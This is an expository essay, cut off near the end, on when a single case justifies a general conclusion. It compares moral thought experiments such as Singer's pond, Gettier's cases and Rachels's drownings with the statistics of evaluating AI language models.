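# Generalising from single test cases in thought experiments and AI model evaluation

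## Test cases, target populations and three kinds of validity

Generalising from a single case means drawing a conclusion about many cases from one. Moral philosophers do this when they imagine a situation, decide what would be right in it, and base a principle on that verdict. People who use AI models do it when they ask a model one question and decide from the answer what the model is good for. Critics of both practices object that the one case may be unlike the rest, and this objection is only sometimes fair. Most of the terms for judging whether it is fair come from experimental science and the theory of psychological testing.

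In a well-known example from ethics, Peter Singer asked his readers in 1972 to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy their clothes, but the child would die if they didn't, so plainly they ought to wade in. The case illustrates the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Singer went on to argue that helping the world's poor is therefore a duty and not an act of charity. In an example from AI, a user asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive to a car wash down the road, is advised to walk, and concludes that the model cannot reason.

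A test case is a single imagined scenario, question or prompt put to a person or an AI model, such as the pond or the car wash question. The conclusion drawn from it covers a much larger set of cases, called the target population, which people often leave unstated. The chatbot user might have in mind a conclusion about errands or about every question that takes some thought, and one bad answer supports the two conclusions to very different degrees. Singer took more care. Dowding (2022) points out in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* that a large part of Singer's argument deals with the differences between the pond and world poverty, such as distance and the presence of other people who could help. Dowding adds another difference. If a child were drowning in the pond every day, a passer-by might do better to persuade others to help build a fence, and the matching response to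 poverty would be structural change rather than direct aid.

### Existence, universal and rate claims

How much one case can do for a conclusion depends partly on the form of the conclusion.

| Claim | What it states | Example in ethics | Example about an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | Something happens at least once | In at least one situation, it is wrong to kill one person to save five | The model can solve an olympiad problem |
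| Universal claim | Something holds in every case | Lying is always wrong | The model never reveals a password |
| Rate claim | How often something happens across the target population | Most broken promises wrong somebody | The model gets nine in ten tax questions right |

Everyday wording hides these differences. "The model can do this" and "the model cannot do this" need very different evidence, although they are worded alike. The first is an existence claim, while the second is a universal one, since it means that the model fails every time.

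Moral principles are usually universal claims. Rates are more common in research on what people think about moral cases. Dowding cites experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene in which about one participant in five disapproved of a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. That figure is a rate across people judging the same case, so it does not measure how often diverting a trolley would be right.

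### Internal, external and construct validity

A test has internal validity if it supports its conclusion about the case tested, free of confounding factors, meaning anything else that could have produced the same result. Suppose an AI model solves one problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, and we conclude that it worked out the solution. Old olympiad problems circulate online with their solutions, so if the model's training text included this one, the model may have reproduced a solution instead of finding it. If it did, our conclusion would be wrong even though the model's answer was correct.

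Even if the system did work the problem out, it might not do as well on other problems. External validity is whether a conclusion that is correct for the case tested also holds for other cases. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) discuss the claim that a system good at olympiad problems can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. They find this inference reasonable because, in their view, olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques. This reason is weaker than they allow, since the contest sets problems that school students can solve without university mathematics. But they argue in the right way, because generalising a result from one kind of problem to another requires naming something the two share.

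Salaudeen and colleagues also consider a much bolder claim, that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. They call reasoning a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly, unlike a criterion such as accuracy on the questions in a given textbook. Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality that people say it measures, such as reasoning or honesty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of this kind to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to assess things like personality that they could not verify directly. A score that falls short of measuring reasoning can still support a more modest claim about olympiad problems.

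A test can have one kind of validity and lack another. Sartori (2023), in *Putting the ‘Experiment’ back into the ‘Thought Experiment’*, defines an internally valid result as one that correctly ascribes a property to the system studied, under the conditions of the experiment. An externally valid result is one that is true of a designated target. External validity is always relative to a target, so the same result can hold for one population and not for another. Sartori gives the example of the drug benoxaprofen, which had a negligible rate of side effects in randomised trials on people of many ages. The patients who later took the drug were mostly old, and among them the rate was significant. The trials could still have been internally valid, because they tested people of all ages rather than the elderly in particular.

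These terms now have some regulatory weight. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Dowding applies internal and external validity to imagined cases too. With the pond, the internal problem is finding which feature of the story produces the verdict. It may be the one in Singer's principle, that the rescuer gives up so little compared with a life, or it may be that the child is close by or that nobody else is around. Philosophers try to separate such features with a matched pair, two cases that differ in only one feature. In James Rachels's bathtub cases, for example, one man drowns a child and another lets a child drown.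 Psychologists turn a case into a vignette, a short written scenario that they give to participants in an experiment.

The external problem is harder. In the story, wading in is certain to save the child, but no donor to a charity has that certainty. Dowding argues that imagined cases with built-in certainty do not generalise to the actual world, where nothing is certain. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a small chance of failure would hardly excuse the passer-by. A large chance might, but we can't determine from the story alone how large it would have to be.

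### Why the same prompt can bring different answers

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that have been trained further to follow instructions. The prompt is the text given to the model, such as a question along with any instructions or documents. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one piece, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

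The picking is usually partly random. If one early pick differs, the rest of the answer follows from it, so the same prompt can produce a different answer. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) gives this as the most common explanation for runs that disagree. A setting called temperature controls how random the picking is. At zero the software always picks the most probable piece, which should make every answer identical, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary, for reasons such as batching. In batching, the company that runs the model processes many requests together, and the grouping can slightly alter the arithmetic. The same underlying model may also have materially different capabilities when different companies serve it.

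To compare models, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Here too, people generalise from the cases tested to a larger population without saying so. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) try to make this step explicit in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's summary of their work, *New Report*, they distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The evidence then shows that one model is better at the questions in the set, but not whether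 it is better at similar questions in general.

### Run-to-run and between-case variance

A model tested on a handful of prompts will give mixed results, for two reasons. Run-to-run variance is how much results differ when the model gets the same case again. Between-case variance is how much results differ from one case to another.

NIST gives an example from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any given question, but their performance varied more between questions. Someone who tried one table problem would therefore learn a fair amount about that problem but rather little about the others. The result from one logic problem would be less reliable even for that problem, because a second run might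 reverse it.

Single-run accuracy (pass@1) is the share of prompts that a model answers correctly on one attempt. All-runs accuracy (pass^k) is the share that it answers correctly on every one of k attempts. Suppose that, out of ten prompts, model A always gets the same nine right and the tenth wrong, while model B has a 90% chance of getting each prompt right on every attempt. Both have a single-run accuracy of about 90%. Over four attempts, model A's all-runs accuracy is still 90%, but model B's drops to about 66%, which is a large difference for a user who needs the same task done correctly every day.

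Papers use different names for the two variances. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls run-to-run variance "prediction variance" and between-case variance "data variance". *Brittlebench* (2026) also separates the effect of rewording a question from the question's difficulty. Both belong to between-case variance, since a reworded prompt is a new test case.

In most evaluation work, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), researchers choose a prompt, run the model once and treat the output as the model's behaviour under that prompt. In the paper's repeated samples, between 10% and 34% of the variance was within a single model. The task was to generate creative ideas, where variety is welcome, so the share could well differ for arithmetic or factual questions.

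### How far thought experiments resemble model tests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes thought experiments as "basically devices of the imagination", used for purposes ranging from entertainment to choosing between theories. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, breaks them down into scenarios, questions and arguments. A user trying out a chatbot supplies a scenario and a question in the prompt but tends to skip the argument connecting the answer to a general conclusion.

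A case's external validity matters when the case is the evidence for a claim. Dowding says it is less important when the case only illustrates an argument that has independent support. The same is true of a prompt in a product demonstration.

The two fields use test cases as evidence of different things. A philosopher uses an imagined case to work out what it is correct to judge, and an evaluator uses a prompt to record what a system does. If many people reject a philosopher's verdict, they may be mistaken, a point Dowding makes about whole cultures. A model's output can't be mistaken in that sense when it is taken as a record, because even poor advice, such as the chatbot's advice to walk to the car wash, shows what the model did.

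Testing advice involves both kinds of inquiry. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives a model acting as adviser to a household a type of survey that economists use to find out what people would pay for something. The paper counts departures from what economic theory predicts as mistakes rather than preferences. An evaluator working this way needs both a record of the answer and an argument about what a good answer would have been.

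Tests are much easier to repeat on models than on people. An evaluator can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, each time in a new conversation. A philosopher who reconsiders Singer's pond case remembers her last verdict, and the order in which people consider a series of cases can affect their judgment of each. But developers keep replacing their models, while Singer's case stays as he wrote it, so *Validity Without Ground Truth* makes stability across model versions part of reliability.

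The deepest difference concerns external validity. Galileo imagined a perfectly round ball rolling down one frictionless slope and up another, and concluded that it would climb back to its starting height. A real ball falls a little short. Sartori treats the external validity of such a case as accurate representation. The imagined system represents a real one, and the result carries over to the extent that it is true of the real system. He leaves moral thought experiments out of his account because it is not clear whether they represent anything or, if they do, what. Dowding similarly worries that, while one can in principle calculate how far a real lever will depart from a textbook's ideal lever, it is not always clear which similarities between a story and its target matter.

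Model tests are like Galileo's case in this respect. An evaluator who doubts that a result carries over can collect more cases from the target population and count how often it holds. A philosopher who doubts that the verdict on the pond carries over to famine relief can also collect more cases, but she has to reach a verdict on each one and argue about which differences between the cases matter.

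## What one case can prove: counterexamples, existence claims and uniform kinds

One case can refute a universal claim but usually can't prove one. The claim that lying is always wrong is false if there is even one situation in which a lie is permissible. A situation in which a lie is wrong proves only the existence claim that some lies are wrong.

The moral philosopher Frances Kamm states this asymmetry in *Intricate Ethics* (2006). It limits what we can conclude from James Rachels's two bathtub drownings. Suppose we judge that the man who lets a child drown acts just as badly as the man who drowns one. That judgment supports the claim that killing is never worse than letting die, but only in one instance. Killing might still be worse in other circumstances, since other features can change how much the difference between killing and letting die matters. A single pair of cases in which killing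 is clearly worse would refute the claim.

### Gettier's cases against a definition of knowledge

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave famous counterexamples to the view that a person knows something exactly when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. This definition combines two universal claims, that all knowledge is justified true belief and that all justified true belief is knowledge. Gettier attacked only the second.

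In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he is right only by luck. Gettier takes it to be clear that this belief isn't knowledge.

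The argument relies on two assumptions, which Gettier states at the start. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is when he believes that Jones will get the job. The second is that someone who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is also justified in believing the second. A philosopher who rejects either assumption can say that Smith's belief about the coins was never justified, and so keep the definition.

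Gettier's second case is similar. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and he has no idea where his friend Brown is. He picks Barcelona at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Logically, one case is enough to refute the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, but having both makes it less likely that our verdict comes from some quirk of the story about the coins.

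A definition of knowledge is supposed to hold in every possible case, so a merely possible case can refute it. Gettier therefore didn't need to find a real Smith or show that such situations are common. Claims about what generally happens are harder to refute. David Hume held that all our simple ideas are copies of earlier sensations. He described a person who has seen every shade of blue except one, and admitted that this person could probably imagine the missing shade. Hume kept his principle anyway because the exception was so unusual. That's reasonable if he meant to describe how minds normally work, but not if he meant that there are no exceptions.

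### When a theory can outweigh an intuition

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that even a good counterexample doesn't refute a theory by itself. It shows only that either the theory or an auxiliary assumption is false, such as the assumption that our intuitive judgments about hypothetical cases are a good guide to the truth. This is logically correct, but it applies just as much to science, where a thermometer reading refutes a prediction only if the thermometer works. In practice, we have to decide whether to have more confidence in the theory or in the judgment.

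Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that we should sometimes keep a theory even when it conflicts with our intuition about a case. He points out that philosophers are inconsistent about this. Many give up a theory of knowledge after one such conflict, yet few regard utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good, as refuted because it sometimes seems to recommend punishing an innocent person. Weatherson thinks those working on knowledge are usually the ones making the mistake.

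On his account, fitting our intuitions about cases is only one of four things that make a philosophical theory good. A good theory also has no unacceptable theoretical consequences, explains an important concept in terms of other important concepts, and is simple. People once believed that whales were fish, so a theory of fish that left whales out would have seemed wrong to them. It was still the better theory, because living in water turned out not to be the most important thing fish share.

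Weatherson's best example is about the word "voluntary". Gilbert Ryle had the intuition that an innocent act such as scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice argued that it's odd to call an act voluntary unless there is a reason to raise the question, and that we can easily mistake this oddness for falsity. So head-scratching is voluntary, and we can keep the simpler account of the word.

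By Weatherson's own standards, justified true belief looks hard to defend in the same way. He says only that it is possible, "although perhaps not likely", that we should keep the theory and give up the intuition. In his view, a counterexample counts less against a theory if the intuition is weak, if the case is fantastic, or if we can explain why the case misleads us. The intuition about Smith is strong, and his story is contrived but hardly fantastic. Similar cases are also easy to invent, such as someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock. Weatherson accepts that Gettier found a large class of problem cases, and he has no explanation of the intuition to match Grice's. He does mention a 2001 report that not everybody shares the intuition, but according to the Wikipedia article *Edmund Gettier*, later studies failed to replicate that result.

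That leaves simplicity, and here Weatherson reports Peter Klein's objection that justified true belief may not be a simple category. It lumps together beliefs that are justified, in some sense, because they are true and beliefs that are both justified and true by coincidence. If Klein is right, we gain little by ignoring our intuition to keep the definition. Weatherson finds this argument compelling at first sight, and notes that it uses the counterexample as he recommends, to find out what is wrong with the theory. So while Weatherson is probably right that a good theory can outweigh an intuition, the justified true belief theory doesn't seem good enough.

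### One success or one failure by an AI model

One actual counterexample disproves a universal claim, however well the claim fits everything else we know. If a developer claims that its model never reveals a password, and a user gets it to reveal one, the claim is false.

Mizrahi's point still applies, because a report of a failure also relies on auxiliary assumptions. Someone may have faked the screenshot, or the model may have made up a string that only looked like a password. But we can check these assumptions. Weatherson describes Robert Cummins's complaint that nobody can check intuition the way people could check Galileo's telescope, by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then going to look at them. An evaluator who doubts a reported failure can do a similar check by comparing the string with the real password.

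If a model writes a program that does what the user asked for, that one success proves that the model can write such a program and refutes the claim that no model could. How much a success shows about ability depends on how easily it could have happened by luck. Guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows anything. A long working program is almost impossible to produce by luck, so one is enough to show ability, as long as the model didn't copy it from its training text.

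A single success or failure doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Suppose a weak model succeeds at a type of task one time in fifty, and a strong model fails one time in fifty. If somebody tries each model fifty times, there is about a 64% chance that the weak one succeeds at least once, and the same chance that the strong one fails at least once. So a report of one success or one failure could easily come from either model.

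Sometimes the existence claim is all we need. A mathematician who can check proofs quickly may be happy with a model that finds a correct proof once in fifty attempts, because she can throw the other attempts away. But a bank can't use a model that leaks a password once in fifty conversations. The bank would like to know that the model never leaks passwords. No number of leak-free tests can prove this, though a long run of them does limit how high the leak rate is likely to be. Similarly, a single failure doesn't prove that a model *cannot* do something, because it might succeed on the next attempt.

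### Why one sample of bismuth is enough

The rule that one positive case can't establish a general conclusion has exceptions. In 1843, John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough, while in other cases a huge number of instances, with no known exception, hardly helps. When a chemist announces the properties of a new substance, we assume that they hold for every sample, as long as the chemist did the experiment properly. But if one reliable witness reported catching a grey crow, we would believe the report, no matter how many black crows people had seen. Mill thought that anyone who could explain the difference would have solved the problem of induction, the problem of how to justify inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones.

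Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences with the same form. The first is that because some samples of bismuth, a metallic element, melt at 271°C, all samples do. The second is that because some samples of wax melt at 91°C, all samples do. The inference about bismuth is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on measurements of a few samples. The inference about wax is bad because "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which needn't melt at the same temperature.

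Since the form is the same, Norton concludes that something else must justify the good inference. He thinks it is the chemical fact that samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties. This is his material theory of induction, on which facts about a particular subject justify the inferences we can make within it. This fact covers only some properties, so we can infer the melting point of other lumps of bismuth from one lump, but not their shape. There can also be exceptions, such as sulfur, which comes in different forms with different melting points.

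Norton argues that a general rule such as "generalise only within uniform groups" cannot replace particular facts about things like bismuth and wax, because we need those facts to say what "uniform" means. Without them, a uniform group is just a group within which generalising works, and the rule is circular.

Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, describes how Marie Curie prepared one sample of radium chloride and inferred that every other sample would have the same crystal properties. Nineteenth-century discoveries about crystals justified this inference. McCaskey, in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, agrees that attempts to treat induction as a matter of form have caused trouble, but says that Norton has the history wrong, because theories like his were dominant in antiquity and again from the Renaissance to the mid-1800s.

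One worry is that the facts that justify generalising from one case come from earlier inductions. Chemists had to examine many elements before they could trust one sample of a new element. So a single case is enough only for people who already know a lot about other cases of the same kind.

Some facts about AI models also justify generalising from one case. If a chatbot rejects a file for exceeding a size limit, it will reject other files of that size too, because an ordinary line of code enforces the limit. Its accuracy on tax questions, like the melting point of wax, can vary from case to case. Tax questions include looking up a rate and deciding whether a complicated exemption applies, and a model that can do one may not be able to do the other.

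In ethics, the principle that we should judge like cases alike comes closest to justifying a generalisation from one case. If the passer-by at Singer's pond has a duty to wade in, so does anyone whose situation is the same in all morally relevant respects. But without a list of those respects, the principle is as uninformative as the rule about uniform groups, so Singer couldn't rely on the pond alone.

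### How people generalise from one instance

People seem to take uniformity into account. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, tested this on 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a statistics course. The students imagined exploring a little-known island in the Pacific, where they encountered samples of a rare element called floridium, a bird called the shreeble and men from a tribe called the Barratos. Some students read about one example of each, others about three or twenty. Every example in a sample had the same property, and the students estimated what percentage of the whole group had it.

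After one sample of floridium conducted electricity, students most often estimated that 100% of floridium would. They also most often answered 100% when one sample burned with a green flame, and when one Barratos man had brown skin. But they didn't conclude from one obese Barratos man that the whole tribe was obese. Even with twenty obese men, or twenty blue shreebles, their estimates were less extreme than for a single sample of floridium.

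The students also explained their guesses. This table shows how many said the group was uniform in the property and how many said it varied, with the average estimate each set of students gave across all three sample sizes. The rest gave other reasons, many of which only restated the guess.

| Property of the sample | Said the group was uniform | Their average estimate | Said the group varied | Their average estimate |
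|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Barratos man is brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreeble nests in eucalyptus | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreeble is blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos man is obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

Larger samples clearly changed the students' estimates for obesity, which most of them expected to vary. For the colour of shreebles, the effect was too weak to be statistically significant. The students wrote down their reasons after guessing, so some may have been rationalising, but the pattern fits Norton's answer to Mill quite well.

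However, Norton's licence is a fact about the group, while the students had only beliefs about it, which could be wrong. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment by Quattrone and Jones in which students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a video of one student making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. They generalised more readily from him when they thought he came from the other university. When Nisbett and colleagues repeated this with Michigan students, who watched supposed students from Michigan or Ohio State, the difference was about as large but only marginally significant. People may see less variety in groups they don't know well. If so, someone new to AI models might be especially quick to judge them by one answer.

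People can also put too much weight on a case because it is their own. In another of the experiments, students advised a fictional school-leaver choosing between two colleges. His friends at one college liked it and his friends at the other had many complaints, but he spent a day at each and got the opposite impression. 74% of the students who read this version recommended the college he had enjoyed visiting. In a second version, he chose what to see by dropping a pencil onto lists of classes and activities, and only 56% recommended that college. Choosing at random made his visits better evidence, but it also reminded students how little of each college he had seen.

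### A worked example: one failure and two possible failure rates

Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, lets us calculate how much one case should change our minds. Suppose an accountant is thinking of using a model to answer clients' tax questions. To keep things simple, she assumes the model gets either 1% or 20% of these questions wrong. From what she has read, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1%. She then picks one client's question at random, and the model gets it wrong.

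Of 1,000 accountants in her position, 900 would have the model that fails 1% of the time, and about 9 of them would see a failure on their first question. The other 100 would have the model that fails 20% of the time, and about 20 of them would see one. That makes about 29 failures, 20 of them from the worse model. So after one wrong answer, the probability that she has the worse model rises from 10% to 20/29, or about 69%, and the chance of an error on her next question rises from about 3% to 14%.

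A correct answer would have been much weaker evidence. It would have lowered the probability of the worse model from 10% to about 8%, because both models usually answer correctly. Once she has seen a failure, it takes about fourteen correct answers in a row to bring that probability back to 10%. If she had also considered the hypothesis that the model never fails, one genuine failure would have ruled it out.

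All of this assumes that she picked the question at random. Suppose instead that she heard about the failure from someone who tried 100 questions and would have reported any failure he found. Even a model with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 questions, and the worse model is practically certain to. So after hearing his report, she should raise her probability for the worse model only from 10% to about 15%.

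The result also depends on the hypotheses she starts with, which Bayes's theorem doesn't supply. Norton counts the theorem among the universal templates that work only when facts about the subject support their use. If the accountant knew that the model got either all questions of a certain type right or all of them wrong, she would be in the same position as the chemist with a sample of bismuth, and could tell which was true from one answer.

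## Matched pairs of imagined cases in ethics

One wrong answer can reveal a lot when the question was picked at random. Moral philosophers instead design their cases, often as matched pairs that differ in one feature. If we judge the two cases differently, that feature should be the reason. Scientists do much the same when they change one thing in an experiment and hold the rest fixed. The method's weakness is that it tests the feature against only one background, the details the two cases share, and the feature may matter more or less against another.

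### Rachels's two drownings

In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors, in some circumstances, to stop treatment that was keeping a dying patient alive. One defence of this policy is that killing someone is in itself worse than letting them die. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, tried to show that it isn't.

Rachels asked his readers to compare two men. Smith will inherit a large sum of money if his six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones will also inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies, and he too goes into the bathroom meaning to drown the child. But as he walks in, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands there, ready to push the child's head back under if he has to, but the child drowns without his help.

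Rachels says that the cases have to be "exactly alike" in every other way, since otherwise we couldn't be confident that it was this difference that affected our verdicts. Smith and Jones have the same motive and the same plan, and a child dies in each case. Rachels expects us to agree that Jones behaved no better than Smith. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The two cases are alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
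2. What Jones did was no better than what Smith did.
3. So, in this pair, the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference.
4. If a factor makes no difference in one pair of otherwise identical cases, it never makes a difference in itself.
5. So killing is never in itself worse than letting die.

Rachels can accept that most actual killings are worse than most actual cases of letting die, but he attributes the difference to other factors, such as murderers' usual motives. If he is right, it is no worse in itself for a doctor to give a patient a lethal injection out of kindness than to let the patient die for the same reason.

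The argument needs step 4 to get from the bathroom to the hospital, but Rachels doesn't state it.

### Kagan's hidden premise

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called the assumption behind step 4 the ubiquity thesis. It holds that a factor that makes a moral difference anywhere makes one everywhere. If a factor is genuinely relevant, Kagan wrote, then "for any pair of cases" that differ only in that factor, "the cases in that pair will differ in moral status" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). If the thesis is true, one pair without a moral difference shows that the factor is irrelevant, and one pair with a difference shows that it matters everywhere. People on both sides of the debate about killing can therefore be tempted to rely on it.

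Kagan traces the thesis to the idea that moral factors add up. On this view, each good or bad feature of an act contributes a fixed amount, whatever the act's other features, and the act's status is the total. But factors could combine in other ways. How much we blame a driver for an accident might depend on the damage multiplied by how careless he was. If he wasn't careless at all, doubling the damage wouldn't add any blame.

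Some made-up numbers show how step 4 can fail. Suppose that

badness = 4K + 6M − 4KM

where K is 1 if the agent kills and 0 if he lets someone die, and M is 1 if he acts from malice and 0 if he doesn't. The last part of the formula, −4KM, is an interaction term. It only has an effect when killing and malice occur together, and then it cancels out what killing would have added.

| | Killing (K = 1) | Letting die (K = 0) | Difference |
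|---|---|---|---|
| With malice (M = 1) | 4 + 6 − 4 = 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Without malice (M = 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If this formula were correct, Rachels's readers would be right about Smith and Jones, who both score 6. They would still be wrong to conclude that killing is never worse in itself, because Smith and Jones are both in the row with malice and the kind doctors are in the row without it.

The formula doesn't show that killing is worse when there is no malice, because nobody has measured badness, and a defender of Rachels could reasonably ask why malice would cancel anything. But step 4 is still unsupported, because it requires a reason to rule out such interactions, and the drownings don't provide one. Other pairs suggest that interactions do happen. If a murderer is chasing you, you may push him into a pit to save your life, and you may also keep quiet as he runs towards the pit. The difference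 between doing and allowing harm doesn't seem to matter here, but few people would conclude that it doesn't matter when the person near the pit is an innocent stranger.

The bathtub cases can also mislead us in a simpler way. Perhaps Smith did behave worse than Jones, but both men are so wicked that we don't notice, just as it's hard to tell which of two very hot curries has more salt. In that case step 2 is false, and this is a problem of internal validity. We can't tell from our verdicts alone whether malice has cancelled the difference or only hidden it. A case in which nobody is wicked would help either way.

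Rachels does discuss a patient with incurable throat cancer who is in terrible pain, will die within days and asks the doctor to end it. If the doctor only stops treatment, the patient may take longer to die, and suffer more, than if the doctor gives a lethal injection. The two options aren't a matched pair, because the amount of suffering also differs, but they are much closer to the policy that Rachels is criticising. They give us a reason to think that letting die is sometimes the worse choice, and that reason doesn't depend on step 4.

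### Kamm and Dancy on context

Frances Kamm calls the general idea the Principle of Contextual Interaction. A feature may have an effect in one context that it doesn't have in another. So if we equalise two cases by adding malice to both, we may also change how much the remaining difference matters.

Jonathan Dancy goes further with his holism about reasons, according to which a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In his example, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Similarly, in a moral case, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but perhaps not if you discover that he stole it from a library.

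Dancy (1985), in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, asks whether we can argue from imaginary cases to real ones at all. Suppose the passer-by at Singer's pond must wade in because the child will otherwise die and the rescue will only muddy his clothes. Another case could share both features and still call for a different verdict, for example if the passer-by is carrying a second child who will bleed to death if he stops. We could add to our principle that there must be no second child, but then we would have to rule out other complications as well, and it isn't clear where the list would end. Dancy concludes that it is "hopeless" to extract principles from an imaginary case and apply them to a real one.

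Roy Sorensen, who has written a book on thought experiments, is much less worried. He thinks such interactions are rare, so they call only for mild vigilance. Medicine offers some support for this attitude. Some drugs are dangerous in combination, but doctors still think they can learn from testing a drug alone, and they watch for the combinations they have reason to suspect.

We can't check every combination of features. Ten features that a situation may have or lack give 1,024 possible backgrounds, and one matched pair tests only one of them. Anyone who generalises from an imagined case therefore has to assume that most features don't interact. That is usually reasonable, since we don't need to check whether the colour of the bathroom tiles would change the verdict on Smith.

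But even a mildly vigilant reader should be suspicious of Rachels's conclusion about doctors. The bathtub cases involve greed and a healthy child, while his target cases involve kindness and a patient who wants to die. Nearly everyone already thinks that motives and consent matter morally, so they are among the first factors to check for an interaction. Sorensen may well be right about thought experiments in general, but that wouldn't help Rachels very much.

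### Problems with matching the cases

Another way to challenge Rachels is to offer a rival pair. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, describes a man who plans to kill his young cousin for an inheritance by releasing a gentle but deadly gas. In one version, he notices that an unrelated gas leak is about to kill the child anyway, so he lets it happen. In the other, he patches the leak so that it won't kill the child, then releases his own gas. Hill thinks both acts are bad but the killing is at least a bit worse. If he is right, Rachels's universal conclusion is false, though it doesn't follow that killing is always worse.

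Hill's earlier cases involved a slit throat, and the philosopher Kopeikin, who sides with Rachels, objected that the extra violence might mislead us. The gas removes the violence, but critics can still point to another difference. The man who patches the leak goes to some trouble to be the one who kills the child, so we may be reacting to how badly he wants to do it. Hill replies that if killing is no worse than letting die, his opponents have to explain why this desire is worse. Killing someone in a green T-shirt is no worse than killing someone in a red one, so a strong preference for green would be strange rather than wicked. This is a good reply, but it may not be enough. Once the man patches the leak, the child is safe for a moment, and he decides on the murder again. We might find that chilling whatever we think about killing and letting die.

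Hill also offers an explanation of why Rachels's cases mislead people. He starts from Thomas Nagel's example of two drunk drivers who each mount a pavement. Only one hits anybody, because the other pavement is empty. When we focus on the role of luck, the two drivers seem equally bad. Hill thinks obvious luck makes any two acts seem more alike, whether or not they are. Luck is obvious in Rachels's pair, since Jones would have had to kill the child if the child hadn't happened to slip. In Kopeikin's version, a coin toss determines whether a man kills or lets die, which makes the luck even more obvious. Hill argues that we would see no difference in such a pair even if killing were worse than letting die, so the pair can't test whether it is.

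Kopeikin's rival explanation, which develops a suggestion by Rachels, is that killing seems worse to us because the media report so many horrible killings and so few horrible cases of letting die. Hill points out that the media may report killings *because* people already think they are worse. He is right that this weakens the explanation, but his own explanation depends on disputed intuitions about luck.

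If Kagan is right about the ubiquity thesis, Hill's verdict and Rachels's could both be correct, though Hill assumes that one must be mistaken. Killing could make a difference in the gas cases and none in the bathroom cases. Malice couldn't explain this, since all four men are murderous, so killing would have to interact with some other factor.

The dispute also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Smith has to move his hands and Jones doesn't, because killing involves doing something. And giving both men the same murderous plan might tempt us to judge their characters, which are equally bad, instead of their acts. Hill suggests relaxing the standard. We could count two cases as matched if they are as similar as possible, given that one is a killing and the other isn't, or if every other difference results from that one. This seems sensible, but it makes the verdict harder to interpret,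 since we might be responding to one of the other differences instead of to the killing itself.

### Vaccines for a million children

Even when a pair is well matched and our verdicts are correct, those verdicts may not apply to real decisions. James Wilson argued in 2016 that this can happen for two reasons. The normative context may differ, because the real situation involves other moral considerations that affect how much a feature matters. Or the causal structure may differ, so that an action doesn't have the effects it had in the story.

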